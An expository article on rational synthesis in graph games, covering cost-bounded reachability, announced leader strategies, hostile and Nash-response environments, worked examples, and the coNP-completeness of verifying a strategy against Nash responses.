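# Rational synthesis in graph games: guaranteeing a cost bound against an environment that pursues its own goals

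## Games on graphs, costs and an announced strategy

Rational synthesis automatically constructs a system that must meet its specification only when the agents around it pursue their own goals. It combines reactive synthesis, the construction of programs directly from specifications, with the branch of game theory that studies players whose interests differ without being opposed. Dana Fisman, Orna Kupferman and Yoad Lustig introduced it in 2010, and most of the work since then has dealt with specifications that a run of the system either satisfies or violates. *As Soon as Possible but Rationally* (Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin, 2024) instead studies a quantitative specification, in which the system must reach a target at a total cost no greater than a given bound.

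### Reactive synthesis

A program that sorts a list reads its input, computes and stops. A reactive system, such as a hardware circuit, a communication protocol or an embedded controller, keeps responding to its surroundings indefinitely. The logician Alonzo Church asked in 1957 how to obtain such a system from a logical description of its correct behaviour. Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* illustrates the problem with an arbiter, a circuit that shares one communication bus between two clients. A client sends a request and waits for a grant. The arbiter must never grant the bus to both clients at once, and it must eventually answer every request. Finkbeiner gives a five-state machine that does this. A much simpler machine also meets both requirements by ignoring the requests and granting the bus to each client in turn.

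J. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved Church's problem in 1969 by treating it as a game. In each round the environment chooses the inputs and then the system chooses the outputs. The system wins if the resulting infinite sequence satisfies the specification, so a winning strategy for the system is a correct implementation. Plays are infinite, but the game graph is finite, so an algorithm can determine who wins. The winner needs only finite memory, so an engineer can build the strategy as a circuit.

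Brice's doctoral thesis *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2024–2025) gives a more physical example, a hydroelectric dam. The vertices of the graph represent water levels and pending decisions. At some vertices the dam's controller chooses whether to release water or supply power, and at others the weather or the electricity grid determines what happens next. When the water is high, rain may cause a flood that no later decision can prevent, so the controller has to release water earlier. A table of one-off choices, the usual picture of a game in economics, does not show how later options depend on earlier moves in this way. The infinite horizon is an idealisation, since no dam runs for ever, but nobody can set a sensible limit on the number of power requests it will receive.

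The arbiter and dam examples both treat the environment as an opponent that wants the specification to fail. This is a reasonable precaution for rain, but a strange way to describe other companies on the same grid, which want to sell electricity, not cause floods. In *Synthesis of Equilibria in Infinite-Duration Games on Graphs*, Bruyère calls a fully antagonistic environment "most often a bold abstraction of reality". The alternative is to give each agent in the environment its own goal, which requires a game with more than one objective.

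### The arena and the cost of a play

An arena is a finite directed graph in which each vertex belongs to exactly one player. Player 0 is the leader, the system under construction. Players 1 to t are the followers, who together make up the environment. A token starts on a given vertex, and the player who owns its current vertex chooses which edge it follows next. Every vertex has at least one outgoing edge, so the token can always move. The infinite path it traces is a play, and any finite beginning of a play is a history. Players see the whole history so far and do not randomise.

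Each player i has a target set Tᵢ of vertices and a weight function wᵢ, which attaches a number to every edge. The weight functions may have nothing to do with one another: w₀ might count seconds and w₁ units of energy. For a play π that visits the vertices π₀, π₁, π₂ and so on, let n be the smallest index at which πₙ lies in Tᵢ. The cost of the play for player i is then

costᵢ(π) = wᵢ(π₀, π₁) + wᵢ(π₁, π₂) + … + wᵢ(πₙ₋₁, πₙ),

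and it is infinite if the play never visits Tᵢ. Every player wants its own cost to be as low as possible.

Once the token has visited a player's target for the first time, nothing later in the play changes that player's cost. The play continues because other players may not have reached their targets yet. If every edge has weight 1, the cost is the number of steps to the first visit. If every edge has weight 0, the cost is 0 when the player reaches its target and infinite otherwise.

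Weights are nonnegative integers unless stated otherwise. With negative weights, a follower might lower its cost each time it repeated a cycle, and then it would have no best response.

A graph with three vertices shows how costs add up. The leader owns a, where play begins, and a single follower owns b. The third vertex, g, is both players' target, and its only outgoing edge leads back to itself.

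| Edge | Leader's weight | Follower's weight |
|---|---|---|
| a → b | 2 | 1 |
| a → g | 7 | 2 |
| b → a | 1 | 0 |
| b → g | 3 | 5 |
| g → g | 1 | 1 |

If the token goes from a to b, then to g, and stays at g forever, the leader's cost is 2 + 3 = 5 and the follower's is 1 + 5 = 6. The loop at g has weight 1 for both players, but it adds nothing to their costs because the token has already reached their target. If the token instead goes from a to b, back to a, and then straight to g, the leader's cost is 2 + 1 + 7 = 10 and the follower's is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. If it moves back and forth between a and b forever, both costs are infinite.

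The leader's cost must not exceed a natural number c, called the bound. With c = 5, only the first of these plays meets the bound.

### Strategies and the announcement

A strategy for a player is a rule that fixes its next move after every history ending at one of its vertices. It may prescribe different moves at the same vertex, depending on how the token got there, and it also covers histories that never come about. In the small graph, three of the leader's strategies are worth comparing:

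- the direct strategy, which moves from a to g at once;
- the patient strategy, which moves from a to b every time;
- the one-try strategy, which moves from a to b the first time and from a to g if the token comes back.

There are infinitely many histories, so a strategy is in general an infinite object that no computer could store. A finite-memory strategy is one that can be carried out by a Mealy machine, which has a finite set of memory states. The machine reads each vertex that the token visits, updates its state, and outputs the next move at the leader's vertices. Strategies that need only one memory state are called memoryless. The direct and patient strategies are memoryless because each always makes the same move at a. The one-try strategy needs two states to tell the first visit from the second. Bruyère and colleagues also consider nondeterministic machines, which leave some choices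 open and so represent a set of strategies, often an infinite one.

The leader announces its strategy before the token moves and cannot change it afterwards. The followers learn the whole strategy, including what the leader would do after histories that nobody expects, and only then choose their own. Together, the players' strategies determine exactly one play, called their outcome. Economists call this arrangement a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied it in the 1930s. It suits programs because designers fix a program's code before anyone interacts with it.

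Once the leader announces a strategy, the followers face a smaller game. The patient strategy in effect deletes the edge from a to g, so the follower's only choice is whether to go on to g or go back each time the token reaches b. The follower's cost is 6 if it goes to g at the first opportunity, increases by 1 with every extra round trip, and is infinite if it never goes to g. A follower that minimises its own cost therefore goes to g at the first opportunity, and the leader's cost is 5.

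Under the one-try strategy, the same follower returns from b to a, and the leader's cost is 10. Moving from b to g would still give the follower a cost of 6, but it knows that returning to a will now lead straight to g, for a total cost of only 3. The safety exit that the one-try strategy adds to the patient strategy removes the follower's incentive to move from b to g.

This is also why the leader must be unable to change its mind. If it could, the follower might return to *a*, hoping the leader would give up waiting and take the direct edge. A leader committed to the patient strategy will not do so.

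### The general question

A play is consistent with a leader strategy σ₀ if every move that the leader makes along it is the one that σ₀ prescribes. Write R(σ₀) for the set of consistent plays that can result when the environment responds rationally to σ₀. The central question is whether the following holds:

∃ σ₀ ∀ π ∈ R(σ₀): cost₀(π) ≤ c

Non-cooperative synthesis is the problem of deciding whether the leader has a strategy that keeps its cost at most c for every rational response. In verification, the strategy is given, usually as a Mealy machine, and the problem is to check whether it meets this condition. Cooperative synthesis requires a leader strategy for which the bound holds for at least one rational response, rather than all of them.

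The meaning of "rational" depends on which plays R(σ₀) contains. If it contains every play consistent with σ₀, the environment may do anything, and the leader has to plan as if it were hostile. It may instead contain the outcomes of Nash responses, where no follower can do better by changing its strategy alone, or the Pareto-optimal plays of an environment that acts as one agent with several goals. With a single follower and a single target, the Nash and Pareto definitions coincide, and the follower picks a play that minimizes its own cost among those that σ₀ allows. Under this definition, the answer in the small graph is yes for c = 5, as the patient strategy shows.

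The announced strategy enters the formula in two places because it both limits the plays that can occur and determines which of them are rational. In a game against a hostile environment, it only limits the plays, so the leader can judge each branch of its plan separately. When followers have their own goals, a choice on one branch can affect what they do elsewhere. For example, what the one-try strategy prescribes on the second visit to a changes the follower's move at b, earlier in the play. A search for a good strategy must account for such effects across the whole tree of histories.

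### Measuring how hard the question is

Computer scientists classify a yes-or-no problem by how much time or memory an algorithm needs to solve it as the input grows. The input here is the graph, the target sets, the weights and the bound. For verification, it also includes the leader's machine. Bruyère and colleagues write the numbers in binary, so a bound with 30 digits can exceed five hundred million. A play that repeats a loop of weight 1 until it breaks the bound may therefore be exponentially longer than the description of the game.

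The classes that matter for these games are the following.

- P: problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps that is at most a polynomial in the size of the input.
- NP: problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
- coNP: problems in which every "no" has such a certificate.
- The second level of the polynomial hierarchy: problems of the form "there is a short x such that for every short y a polynomial-time check succeeds" (the class Σ₂ᴾ), or of the form "for every x there is a y" (the class Π₂ᴾ).
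- PSPACE: problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXPTIME: problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps exponential in a polynomial of the input size.
- NEXPTIME: the counterpart of NP in which the certificate may be exponentially long and the check may take exponential time.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly on every input, even with unlimited time and memory.

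Hardness for NP or PSPACE is evidence that a problem is difficult, but it does not prove that the problem takes exponential time. Whether P equals NP was still open in December 2026. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), expects the two classes to differ but sees no good approach to a proof. Many researchers used to rely on an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(kn) for some constant k > 0, where n is the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies a logical formula built from clauses of three literals each. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a faster algorithm.

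That result does not make every problem in NP easier. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the algorithm does not improve on known methods for subset sum, the problem of whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. The best methods still take roughly 2^(n/2) steps for n numbers. Bruyère and colleagues use subset sum to show that synthesis is hard even with one follower.

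EXPTIME-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm whatever the answer to P versus NP, because the time hierarchy theorem shows that some problems in EXPTIME have none. This applies only to the worst case, and Brice points out that people often run exponential-time algorithms in practice, sometimes even when a polynomial-time one exists but is slow on small inputs. Undecidability rules out a general algorithm of any speed. Bruyère and colleagues prove that non-cooperative synthesis becomes undecidable, for both Nash and Pareto-optimal responses, once the weights may be arbitrary integers.

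## Planning for a hostile environment

If R(σ₀) contains every play consistent with σ₀, the followers are equivalent to a single opponent trying to maximize the leader's cost. The game is then zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. A designer can plan for this case without believing that the environment is actually hostile.

A strategy that keeps the leader's cost within c against a hostile environment also does so if the followers are selfish, collude, misread the announcement, break down or move at random. The designer needs only the arena and the leader's weights and target to find this strategy, so mistakes about the followers' weights and targets cannot invalidate the guarantee. The calculation is also fast, unlike those for most rational synthesis problems.

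### Computing the guaranteed cost

Let val(v), the leader's coalition value, be the lowest cost the leader can guarantee from vertex v when all the other players work against it. The analysis of Nash responses uses the corresponding value for each follower.

The first step is to find the vertices v where val(v) is finite. The computation starts with the leader's target set T₀ and repeatedly adds every leader vertex that has at least one edge into the set and every environment vertex whose edges all lead into it. On a graph with n vertices, this stops after at most n − 1 rounds. The final set is called the attractor, and the leader can force a visit to the target from any vertex in it. Outside the attractor, no leader vertex has an edge into it and every environment vertex has an edge that stays outside, so the environment can keep the token away from the target forever and the value is infinite.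 *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that computes the attractor in time proportional to the number of edges.

The values themselves satisfy three equations:

- val(v) = 0 if v is in T₀;
- val(v) = the minimum of w₀(v, u) + val(u) over all edges v → u, if the leader owns v;
- val(v) = the maximum of w₀(v, u) + val(u) over all edges v → u, if the environment owns v.

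These equations can have several solutions. Suppose the leader owns a vertex v with a loop of weight 0 and an edge of weight 1 to the target. The equation becomes val(v) = min(val(v), 1), which both 0 and 1 satisfy. The true value is 1, since the leader must eventually take the edge of weight 1 to reach the target. In general, the largest solution gives the true values. Brihaye, Geeraerts and colleagues (2014), in *To Reach or not to Reach?*, find it by starting with 0 at the target and infinity everywhere else, then applying the equations repeatedly. After i rounds, the number at a vertex is the cost the leader can guarantee if it has to reach the target within i moves.

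Here is a graph with five vertices. The leader owns s and u, the environment owns p and q, and g is the leader's target. Play begins at s.

| Edge | Leader's weight |
|---|---|
| s → p | 1 |
| s → q | 2 |
| s → g | 10 |
| p → g | 1 |
| p → u | 3 |
| q → g | 2 |
| q → s | 1 |
| u → g | 4 |
| g → g | 1 |

The rounds go as follows.

| Moves allowed | g | u | p | s | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
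| 1 | 0 | 4 | ∞ | 10 | ∞ |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

With one move, the leader can get from s to the target only by the direct edge, at a cost of 10. At p, the environment picks the detour through u, which costs 3 + 4 = 7, over going straight to g, which costs 1. With three moves, the leader can therefore go through p for 1 + 7 = 8, which beats the direct edge. A fifth round changes nothing, so the answer at s is yes for a bound of 8 and no for 7. A leader that always chose q would never arrive, because a hostile environment would send the token back to s every time, even though the route through q could reach the target at a cost of 2 + 2 = 4.

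When no weight is negative, a faster method sets the value of each vertex only once. *On Short Paths Interdiction Problems* (Khachiyan, Boros and colleagues, 2007) developed it for a different problem, in which an adversary blocks roads to make a traveller's shortest route as long as possible. The algorithm extends Dijkstra's method for shortest paths. It settles the target at 0 and works backwards. A leader vertex gets a provisional value from the edge into a settled vertex that gives the lowest cost. An environment vertex gets a provisional value only when all its edges lead to settled vertices, and it takes that value from the edge that gives the highest cost. The algorithm then settles the vertex with the lowest provisional value and repeats. In the example, it settles g at 0, u at 4, p at 7, s at 8 and q at 9.

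The algorithm never has to revise a value, because a leader vertex's remaining edges lead to vertices with values at least as high, and adding a nonnegative weight cannot lower the total. With m edges the running time is O(m + n log n), which matched the best strongly polynomial bound then known for ordinary shortest paths. The opponent does make the problem harder to parallelize. Ordinary shortest paths suit parallel computation, but Khachiyan and colleagues point out that the version with an opponent is P-complete, so a comparable speed-up is unlikely.

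The order of settling also gives the leader a memoryless optimal strategy. At each of its vertices with a finite value, the leader takes the edge that determined that value, which always leads to a vertex settled earlier. Every edge out of a settled environment vertex also leads to one settled earlier, so the token reaches the target within n − 1 moves without repeating a vertex. The environment also has a memoryless optimal strategy, and because it works against anything the leader might do, announcing its plan first does not put the leader at a disadvantage.

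If weights could be negative, the minimising player might need memory to guarantee the lowest possible cost. In an example from Bertrand and colleagues, this player can go to the target at cost 0 or to an opponent's vertex at cost −1. From there the opponent can send the token back at cost 0 or on to the target at cost −50. No memoryless strategy guarantees less than 0, but the player can guarantee −50 or lower by trying the opponent's vertex 50 times before going to the target, which requires counting the attempts.

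### A follower that wants to arrive

Suppose that one follower owns p and q in the five-vertex graph, also wants to reach g, and incurs a cost of 1 on every edge. Under the leader's optimal strategy, the follower goes straight from p to g, and the leader's cost is 2. The hostile analysis gave a bound of 8, which is an overestimate, but it also gave the leader a usable strategy.

Sometimes the leader has no plan that guarantees a finite cost against a hostile environment. For example, a graph might have two vertices, v₀ and x. Play begins at v₀, where a follower chooses whether to loop or move to x. Vertex x is both players' target, and its only edge is a loop. Every edge costs each player 1. A hostile follower loops at v₀ for ever, so val(v₀) is infinite. A follower that minimises its own cost incurs k + 1 if it loops k times before leaving, and an infinite cost if it never leaves. It therefore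 moves to x at once, and the leader's cost is 1. The leader never has a choice of moves in this game, so the difference between 1 and infinity comes entirely from the assumption about the follower.

In most games, the leader's strategy affects whether the follower moves on. *The Complexity of Rational Synthesis* (Condurache, Filiot and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with three vertices, in which players only care whether they reach their targets. The follower owns vertex 1, where it can loop or move to vertex 2, the leader's target. The leader owns vertex 2, where it can loop or move to vertex 3, the follower's target. If the leader announces that it will stay at 2 forever, the follower gains nothing by leaving 1, so it may stay there. If the leader announces that it will go on to 3, every rational follower leaves 1, and both players reach their targets. An analysis that assumes a hostile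 follower cannot find this strategy, because it does not consider what the leader does after reaching its own target.

### From hostile guarantees to rational ones

If a leader strategy σ₀ meets the cost bound c on every play consistent with it, it also meets c against every rational response.

Any rational response to σ₀, whether Nash or Pareto-optimal, results in a play consistent with σ₀. So if every play consistent with σ₀ costs the leader at most c, then so does every play that results from a rational response. This holds for any definition of "rational", as long as the leader keeps to its announced strategy.

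The converse fails. In the game with v₀ and x, the leader's only strategy guarantees the bound 1 against the rational follower, but no bound over all plays.

A designer can therefore compute the hostile value first. If it is at most c, the cost bound can be guaranteed under every definition of rationality. If it is higher, whether the bound can be guaranteed depends on what the followers want, and a strategy that is best against a hostile environment may not be best against a rational one. The three strategies in the earlier graph with vertices a, b and g illustrate this.

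| Leader's strategy | Highest cost over all consistent plays | Cost when the follower minimises its own cost |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 7 | 7 |
| One-try | 10 | 10 |
| Patient | ∞ | 5 |

Only the patient strategy meets a bound of 5 or 6 against the rational follower, but it is also the only one of the three that can leave the leader waiting forever. Whether a saving of 2 is worth that risk depends on how sure the designer is of the follower's goal.

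### Writing assumptions into the specification

Kupferman, Perelli and Vardi note in *Synthesis with rational environments* (2016) that an earlier way to soften the hostile view was to add assumptions about the environment, which can be part of the specification. The leader then needs a strategy such that every play consistent with it either violates the assumptions or meets the bound. The environment is still hostile, but only within those assumptions. This approach suits an environment without goals. For example, an engineer who knows how fast a reservoir can fill can state that limit as an assumption.

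To guarantee a bound on cost, the designer's assumption must also be quantitative. In the game with v₀ and x, a natural assumption is that the follower does not stay at v₀ for ever. The leader then arrives, but with no bound on its cost, since the follower may loop any finite number of times. To meet a bound c, the designer has to assume that the follower loops at most c − 1 times, which is more or less what the analysis was meant to show. If the designer instead states the follower's goal, that goal implies that the follower leaves v₀ immediately.

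A more serious difficulty is that an assumption describes a fixed set of plays, while rational behaviour changes with the announced strategy. In the graph with a, b and g, a designer might observe that the follower always moves from b to g, and make this an assumption. It is true as long as the leader plays the patient strategy. Under the same assumption, the one-try strategy also appears to have a cost of 5, and it includes a safety exit. But once the leader announces the one-try strategy, the follower goes back to a and the leader's cost is 10.

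Assuming that the follower achieves its goal is not enough either. In the three-vertex example, that goal is for the token to visit 3. A leader that stays at 2 for ever makes this impossible, so every play violates the assumption and the strategy passes the test, even though the follower may never leave 1. Condurache and colleagues consider a subtler condition, under which the leader must in effect win whenever the play is the outcome of a Nash response to some leader strategy. Staying at 1 for ever is such an outcome, because it is a rational response to the leader that never leaves 2. This play therefore makes every leader strategy fail the condition, including the one that goes on to 3, so the analysis finds no solution although one exists.

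The approaches also differ in what the designer must know. The hostile analysis requires a complete list of the environment's possible moves. An assumption requires knowing how the environment will behave under the chosen strategy. Rational synthesis requires every follower's target and weights, and a view of how the followers respond to one another. Bruyère and colleagues argue that the overall goals of people or sophisticated robots are often easier to identify than detailed models of how they operate are to build. That seems right for the targets, since it is usually clear where a delivery robot is going. It is less obvious for the weights, and small errors in them can matter. Under the one-try strategy, the follower returns to a because this costs it 3 instead of 6. If the edge from a to g cost it 6 rather than 2, returning would cost it 7, so it would go straight from b to g and the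 leader's cost would fall from 10 to 5.

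## Followers who each pursue their own goal: Nash responses

Brice compares a hospital elevator with a self-driving car. The elevator must reach every requested floor, even while a mischievous child keeps pressing one of the buttons, so its designer should plan for the worst. The car must not kill anyone and, subject to that, should reach its destination in reasonable time. Keeping the car in the garage is the best plan if all the other drivers might be conspiring to kill the passenger.

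A useful model of traffic has to exclude this conspiracy, which it can do by stating what the other drivers want. Each wants to reach its destination at low cost. They have no agreement with one another, and none will take a longer route so that another can take a shorter one. This suggests a model in which every follower chooses its strategy alone to minimise its own cost. These followers can still help the leader, or each other, when their goals are compatible. Alluwaym, Main and Schewe (2026), in *Simple Nash Equilibria for Qualitative Multiplayer Games*, point out that a model excludes this possibility if it treats every component as a competitor of the rest. Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2023), in *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games*, mention earlier applications of Nash equilibria to self-driving cars among human drivers and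 to fair exchange protocols, in which each party wants the other's item and may be tempted to keep its own.

### Stability under a fixed leader strategy

Suppose the leader has announced σ₀. A Nash response consists of strategies σ₁, …, σₜ, one for each follower, such that every follower i and every alternative strategy τᵢ satisfy

costᵢ(σ₀, σ₁, …, σᵢ, …, σₜ) ≤ costᵢ(σ₀, σ₁, …, τᵢ, …, σₜ).

Here the cost of a list of strategies means the cost of its outcome. The two sides of the inequality differ only in follower i's strategy. If some τᵢ violates it, then τᵢ is a profitable deviation, and the followers' strategies are not a Nash response. R(σ₀) is now the set of outcomes of all Nash responses to σ₀.

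With a single follower, the Nash condition means that the follower picks a consistent play of minimum cost. With two or more, each follower's best strategy depends on the strategies of the others, and there may be several Nash responses with very different costs for the leader.

The inequality applies only to the followers. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium it would also apply to the leader, which would remove the benefit of the announcement. Suppose a follower can either stop immediately at a cost of 2 or pass the token to the leader. If the follower stops, the leader never reaches its target. If the follower passes the token, the leader can choose between two edges. The short edge costs the leader 1, but the follower then never reaches its target. The long edge costs the leader 3 and takes the follower to its target at a total cost of 1. If the leader announces the long edge, the follower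 passes the token and the leader reaches its target at a cost of 3.

If the follower keeps its strategy, the leader would save 2 by switching to the short edge, so these two strategies are not a Nash equilibrium of the whole game. The follower's strategy is still a Nash response to the leader's, because the leader cannot switch.

### Recognising an equilibrium outcome from the play alone

Checking the definition directly means comparing each strategy, which is an infinite object, with infinitely many alternatives. A condition on the play itself avoids this. Let Valᵢ(v) be follower i's coalition value at v, with the leader now among follower i's opponents. The algorithm for the leader's value also computes Valᵢ if we replace the leader's weights and target with follower i's.

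A play π is the outcome of a Nash response to at least one leader strategy exactly when it satisfies the following condition:

- whenever π is at a vertex v of a follower i whose target is still unvisited, the cost to follower i of the rest of π is at most Valᵢ(v).

In other words, whenever π visits a vertex owned by a follower, that follower's remaining cost is at most the cost it could guarantee from there if all other players worked against it. If a follower never reaches its target on π, its remaining cost is always infinite, so π may visit that follower's vertices only where its coalition value is also infinite. The condition does not constrain followers that own no vertex on π. *On Relevant Equilibria in Reachability Games* (2019) characterises the outcomes of ordinary Nash equilibria in this way, and Bruyère and colleagues adapt the result by dropping the requirement on the leader.

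To see that every Nash outcome satisfies the condition, suppose that π is the outcome of a Nash response but violates the condition at a vertex v of follower i. Follower i could keep to its strategy until the token reaches v and then switch to one that guarantees a cost of at most Valᵢ(v) from there, whatever the others do. Its cost up to v would stay the same, and its cost from v onwards would be lower because the rest of π costs it more than Valᵢ(v). The switch is therefore a profitable deviation, which contradicts the assumption that π is the outcome of a Nash response.

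Conversely, suppose that π satisfies the condition. Let all the players follow π until some follower i deviates from it. All the others, including the leader, then immediately switch to their best joint strategy against follower i and keep to it forever.

Suppose follower i leaves π at v. If it has already visited its target, its cost cannot change, so it gains nothing. Otherwise it takes an edge from v to another vertex u, and from there the others hold its cost to at least Valᵢ(u). Leaving therefore costs it at least wᵢ(v, u) + Valᵢ(u). This is at least Valᵢ(v), because v belongs to follower i and Valᵢ(v) is the minimum of edge weight plus next vertex's value over all edges from v. By the condition, the rest of π costs follower i at most Valᵢ(v), so it does no better by leaving. The followers' strategies thus form a Nash response to the leader's part of the plan.

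Every vertex has one owner, so all players can see who deviated from π first. The punishing strategies are memoryless, so a player only has to remember how far the token has followed π and, after a deviation, whom to punish. Bruyère notes in *Synthesis of Nash Equilibria and Subgame Perfect Equilibria* that this construction is standard in the theory of repeated games, where it is used to prove the folk theorem.

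Her survey states a simpler condition for objectives that do not depend on any finite prefix of the play, such as the long-run average of the weights. It compares the payoff of the whole play with the value at each vertex. Reachability costs accumulate from the start, so the comparison here uses the remaining cost and stops once the follower reaches its target.

### A threat that removes the leader's guarantee

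The proof allows punishers to harm themselves. This can leave the leader without any guarantee, as in the following game with two followers, A and B. A owns the initial vertex v₀ and can move either to L or, at no cost to anyone, to u. B owns u and chooses between a and b. L, a and b each have a loop as their only outgoing edge, and the leader's only target is a. The leader has nothing to decide, so it has just one strategy.

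| Play | Cost to A | Cost to B | Cost to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₀ → L | 2 | 3 | ∞ |
| v₀ → u → a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| v₀ → u → b | ∞ | 5 | ∞ |

A's coalition value at v₀ is 2. A can secure 2 by going to L, but if A goes to u, a hostile B moves to b and A never arrives. B's coalition value at u is 1, since B can go to a.

The play through a satisfies the condition, because A's remaining cost at v₀ is 1, below its coalition value of 2, and B's remaining cost at u is exactly 1. The play through b fails for both followers. The play to L also satisfies the condition, because A's remaining cost at v₀ equals its coalition value of 2 and B owns no vertex on this play.

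In the response that leads to L, A moves to L, and B plans to move to b if the token ever reaches u. If A alone moved to u instead, the token would end up at b and A's cost would be infinite. If B alone planned to move to a instead, its cost would still be 3, because A moves to L anyway. Neither follower has a profitable deviation, so this is a Nash response, and in it the leader never reaches its target. The leader therefore has no finite guarantee, even though its cost is only 1 in the other Nash response.

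The definition of a Nash response allows this plan even though B would arguably never carry it out, since once the token is at u, moving to b costs B 5 and moving to a costs it 1. The definition compares only the costs of complete plays from v₀, and B incurs no cost for a plan that it never has to carry out. Subgame-perfect equilibrium, a stricter notion, excludes such threats.

Games that model practical situations can also have equilibria of different quality. Bruyère's example of an exchange protocol between two parties has one Nash equilibrium in which both get what they want and another in which neither does. A guarantee against all Nash responses has to cover the bad equilibrium too.

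### When the leader's strategy is already fixed

In the proof above, the leader was one of the punishers, and we could build whatever punishment was needed into its strategy. The condition therefore determines whether a play is a Nash outcome for some leader strategy, which is the question in cooperative synthesis. If a designer has already written the leader's program, the question is instead whether the play is a Nash outcome for that program, which may contain no punishment.

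The graph with vertices a, b and g from the first section illustrates the difference. Against a hostile leader, the follower gains nothing by returning from b to a, because the leader would send the token back each time. Its coalition value at b is therefore 5, the weight of the edge to g. The play from a to b to g has a remaining cost of 5 at b, so it satisfies the condition. It is the response to the patient strategy, but not a response to the one-try strategy, under which returning to a leaves the follower with a remaining cost of 2.

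To get the right answer for a fixed strategy, we build the strategy into the arena. If a Mealy machine implements the strategy, the new arena has a vertex (v, m) for each old vertex v and each memory state m. The token moves as before, and the machine updates the memory state. At a leader vertex, only the edge that the machine chooses remains. Weights and targets carry over, and the condition applies to this product unchanged. In the product with the one-try machine, the follower's coalition value at b is 2. The play through b to g, with its remaining cost of 5, now fails the condition, and the play that returns to a satisfies it.

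For a fixed strategy, it would be a mistake to use the values of the original arena instead of those of the product. The coalition can do at least as much in the original arena as in the product, so its values there are at least as high and the condition is easier to satisfy. The check would still find every Nash response, but it might reject a good program because of plays that cannot be responses to it.

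The product also works for a nondeterministic machine, which leaves some of the leader's moves open. Brice and colleagues use such machines to describe protocols, since an agent may still have some freedom in how to apply a protocol it receives. In their product, an extra player called Demon makes the open choices and gets a payoff of 0 whatever happens. Demon never has a reason to deviate, so it may choose any strategy the machine allows, including the worst one for the leader. Bruyère and colleagues leave the choices to the leader, and they split each step in two so that the machine settles its next memory state before anyone chooses the next vertex. Otherwise, the memory update could depend on a move that had not yet happened.

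In both versions, every Nash response to every strategy the machine allows meets the bound if and only if every equilibrium play in the product meets it.

### Checking a given strategy

Bruyère and colleagues prove that verification against Nash responses is coNP-complete. Every "no" answer therefore has a short certificate, which describes a Nash outcome that costs the leader more than c.

Building the product and computing every follower's coalition value in it both take polynomial time. The remaining task is to find a play in the product that satisfies the condition and costs the leader more than c. This does not require describing the followers' strategies or searching through their possible deviations, because the coalition values already summarise what each deviation could achieve.

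The difficulty is that the play can be very long. Suppose that in the earlier game, where a follower can loop at v₀ before moving to x, the follower's weights are all 0. The follower must still leave v₀ eventually to avoid an infinite cost, but it doesn't matter to the follower when. A play showing that a bound of one billion fails must loop at least a billion times, which is too long to write out vertex by vertex.

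Here one can write "loop a billion times, then leave". In a general arena, the play may interleave many cycles, each adding different amounts to different players' costs. A similar shortcut still works because the sum of the weights along a path depends on how often the path uses each edge, not on the order. A certificate can therefore list, in binary, how many times the path uses each edge.

Parikh automata make this precise. A Parikh automaton has finitely many states, and each transition between them carries a tuple of nonnegative integers, which the automaton adds up as it runs. It accepts if it ends in an accepting state and the totals satisfy given linear constraints. Deciding whether such an automaton accepts anything is NP-complete, even with the numbers in binary. A certificate gives the number of times a path uses each transition. To check it, one confirms that the counts entering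 and leaving each state balance, except at the two ends of the path, that the transitions in use are connected, and that the totals satisfy the constraints. The first two checks ensure that a single path uses every transition the stated number of times. If a valid certificate exists, there is one whose counts have polynomially many digits.

Order does matter in one respect, because a player's cost stops growing at the first visit to its target. The certificate for a Nash counterexample therefore also records the order of the important events:

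1. It states which players reach their targets. If a follower does not, the play must avoid that follower's target and all of its vertices with a finite coalition value.
2. For the followers that do arrive, it lists the first visits to their targets and the first visits to those of their vertices that have a finite coalition value, in the order in which they occur. If the leader arrives, its first visit to its target is in the list as well.
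3. For each listed vertex v of a follower i, a counter adds up wᵢ from the first visit to v until follower i reaches its target. The total must be at most Valᵢ(v).
4. If the leader arrives, another counter adds up w₀ until it does, and the total must be at least c + 1. If the leader never arrives, its cost is infinite and needs no counter.
5. After the last event, the token must be able to reach a cycle that avoids all the forbidden vertices. An ordinary graph search can check this.

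Between two consecutive events, the same counters run throughout, so only the number of times each edge is used matters. The list of events is short, with at most as many entries as there are players and vertices in the product. It is enough to start a counter at the first visit to each vertex because weights are nonnegative, so the follower's remaining cost on any later visit before it arrives is no higher than on the first.

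In the looping game with a bound of one billion, the certificate lists v₀ and then x. The follower's counter ends at 0, which equals its coalition value at v₀, and the leader's counter ends at one billion and one. In the threat game, both followers arrive in the certificate for L, and the leader does not. A's counter from v₀ ends at 2, which equals its coalition value, so the leader's strategy fails for every finite bound.

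Brice and colleagues had already shown that the problem is coNP-complete when every edge has weight 1, in which case every step adds to the cost of a follower that has not yet arrived. The extension to arbitrary nonnegative weights encoded in binary required Parikh automata.

The problem remains coNP-complete when the machine describes many leader strategies at once and all of them have to meet the bound, a result that Bruyère and colleagues call surprising. The upper bound does not change because the certificate describes one play in the product, and that play already includes the leader's open choices along the way. The coalition values account for the leader's open choices after a deviation, so the certificate does not have to name a complete leader strategy.

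Bruyère and colleagues show that this version is hard even with one follower, using the problem of splitting a list of n positive integers, with an even total T, into two parts with equal sums. The follower first either leaves, which costs it nT − T/2 and the leader nothing, or enters a corridor with one stage for each number. At the stage for a number s, the leader can either add s to its own cost and T to the follower's, or add only T − s to the follower's. The machine allows every combination of choices, and the bound is T/2 − 1.

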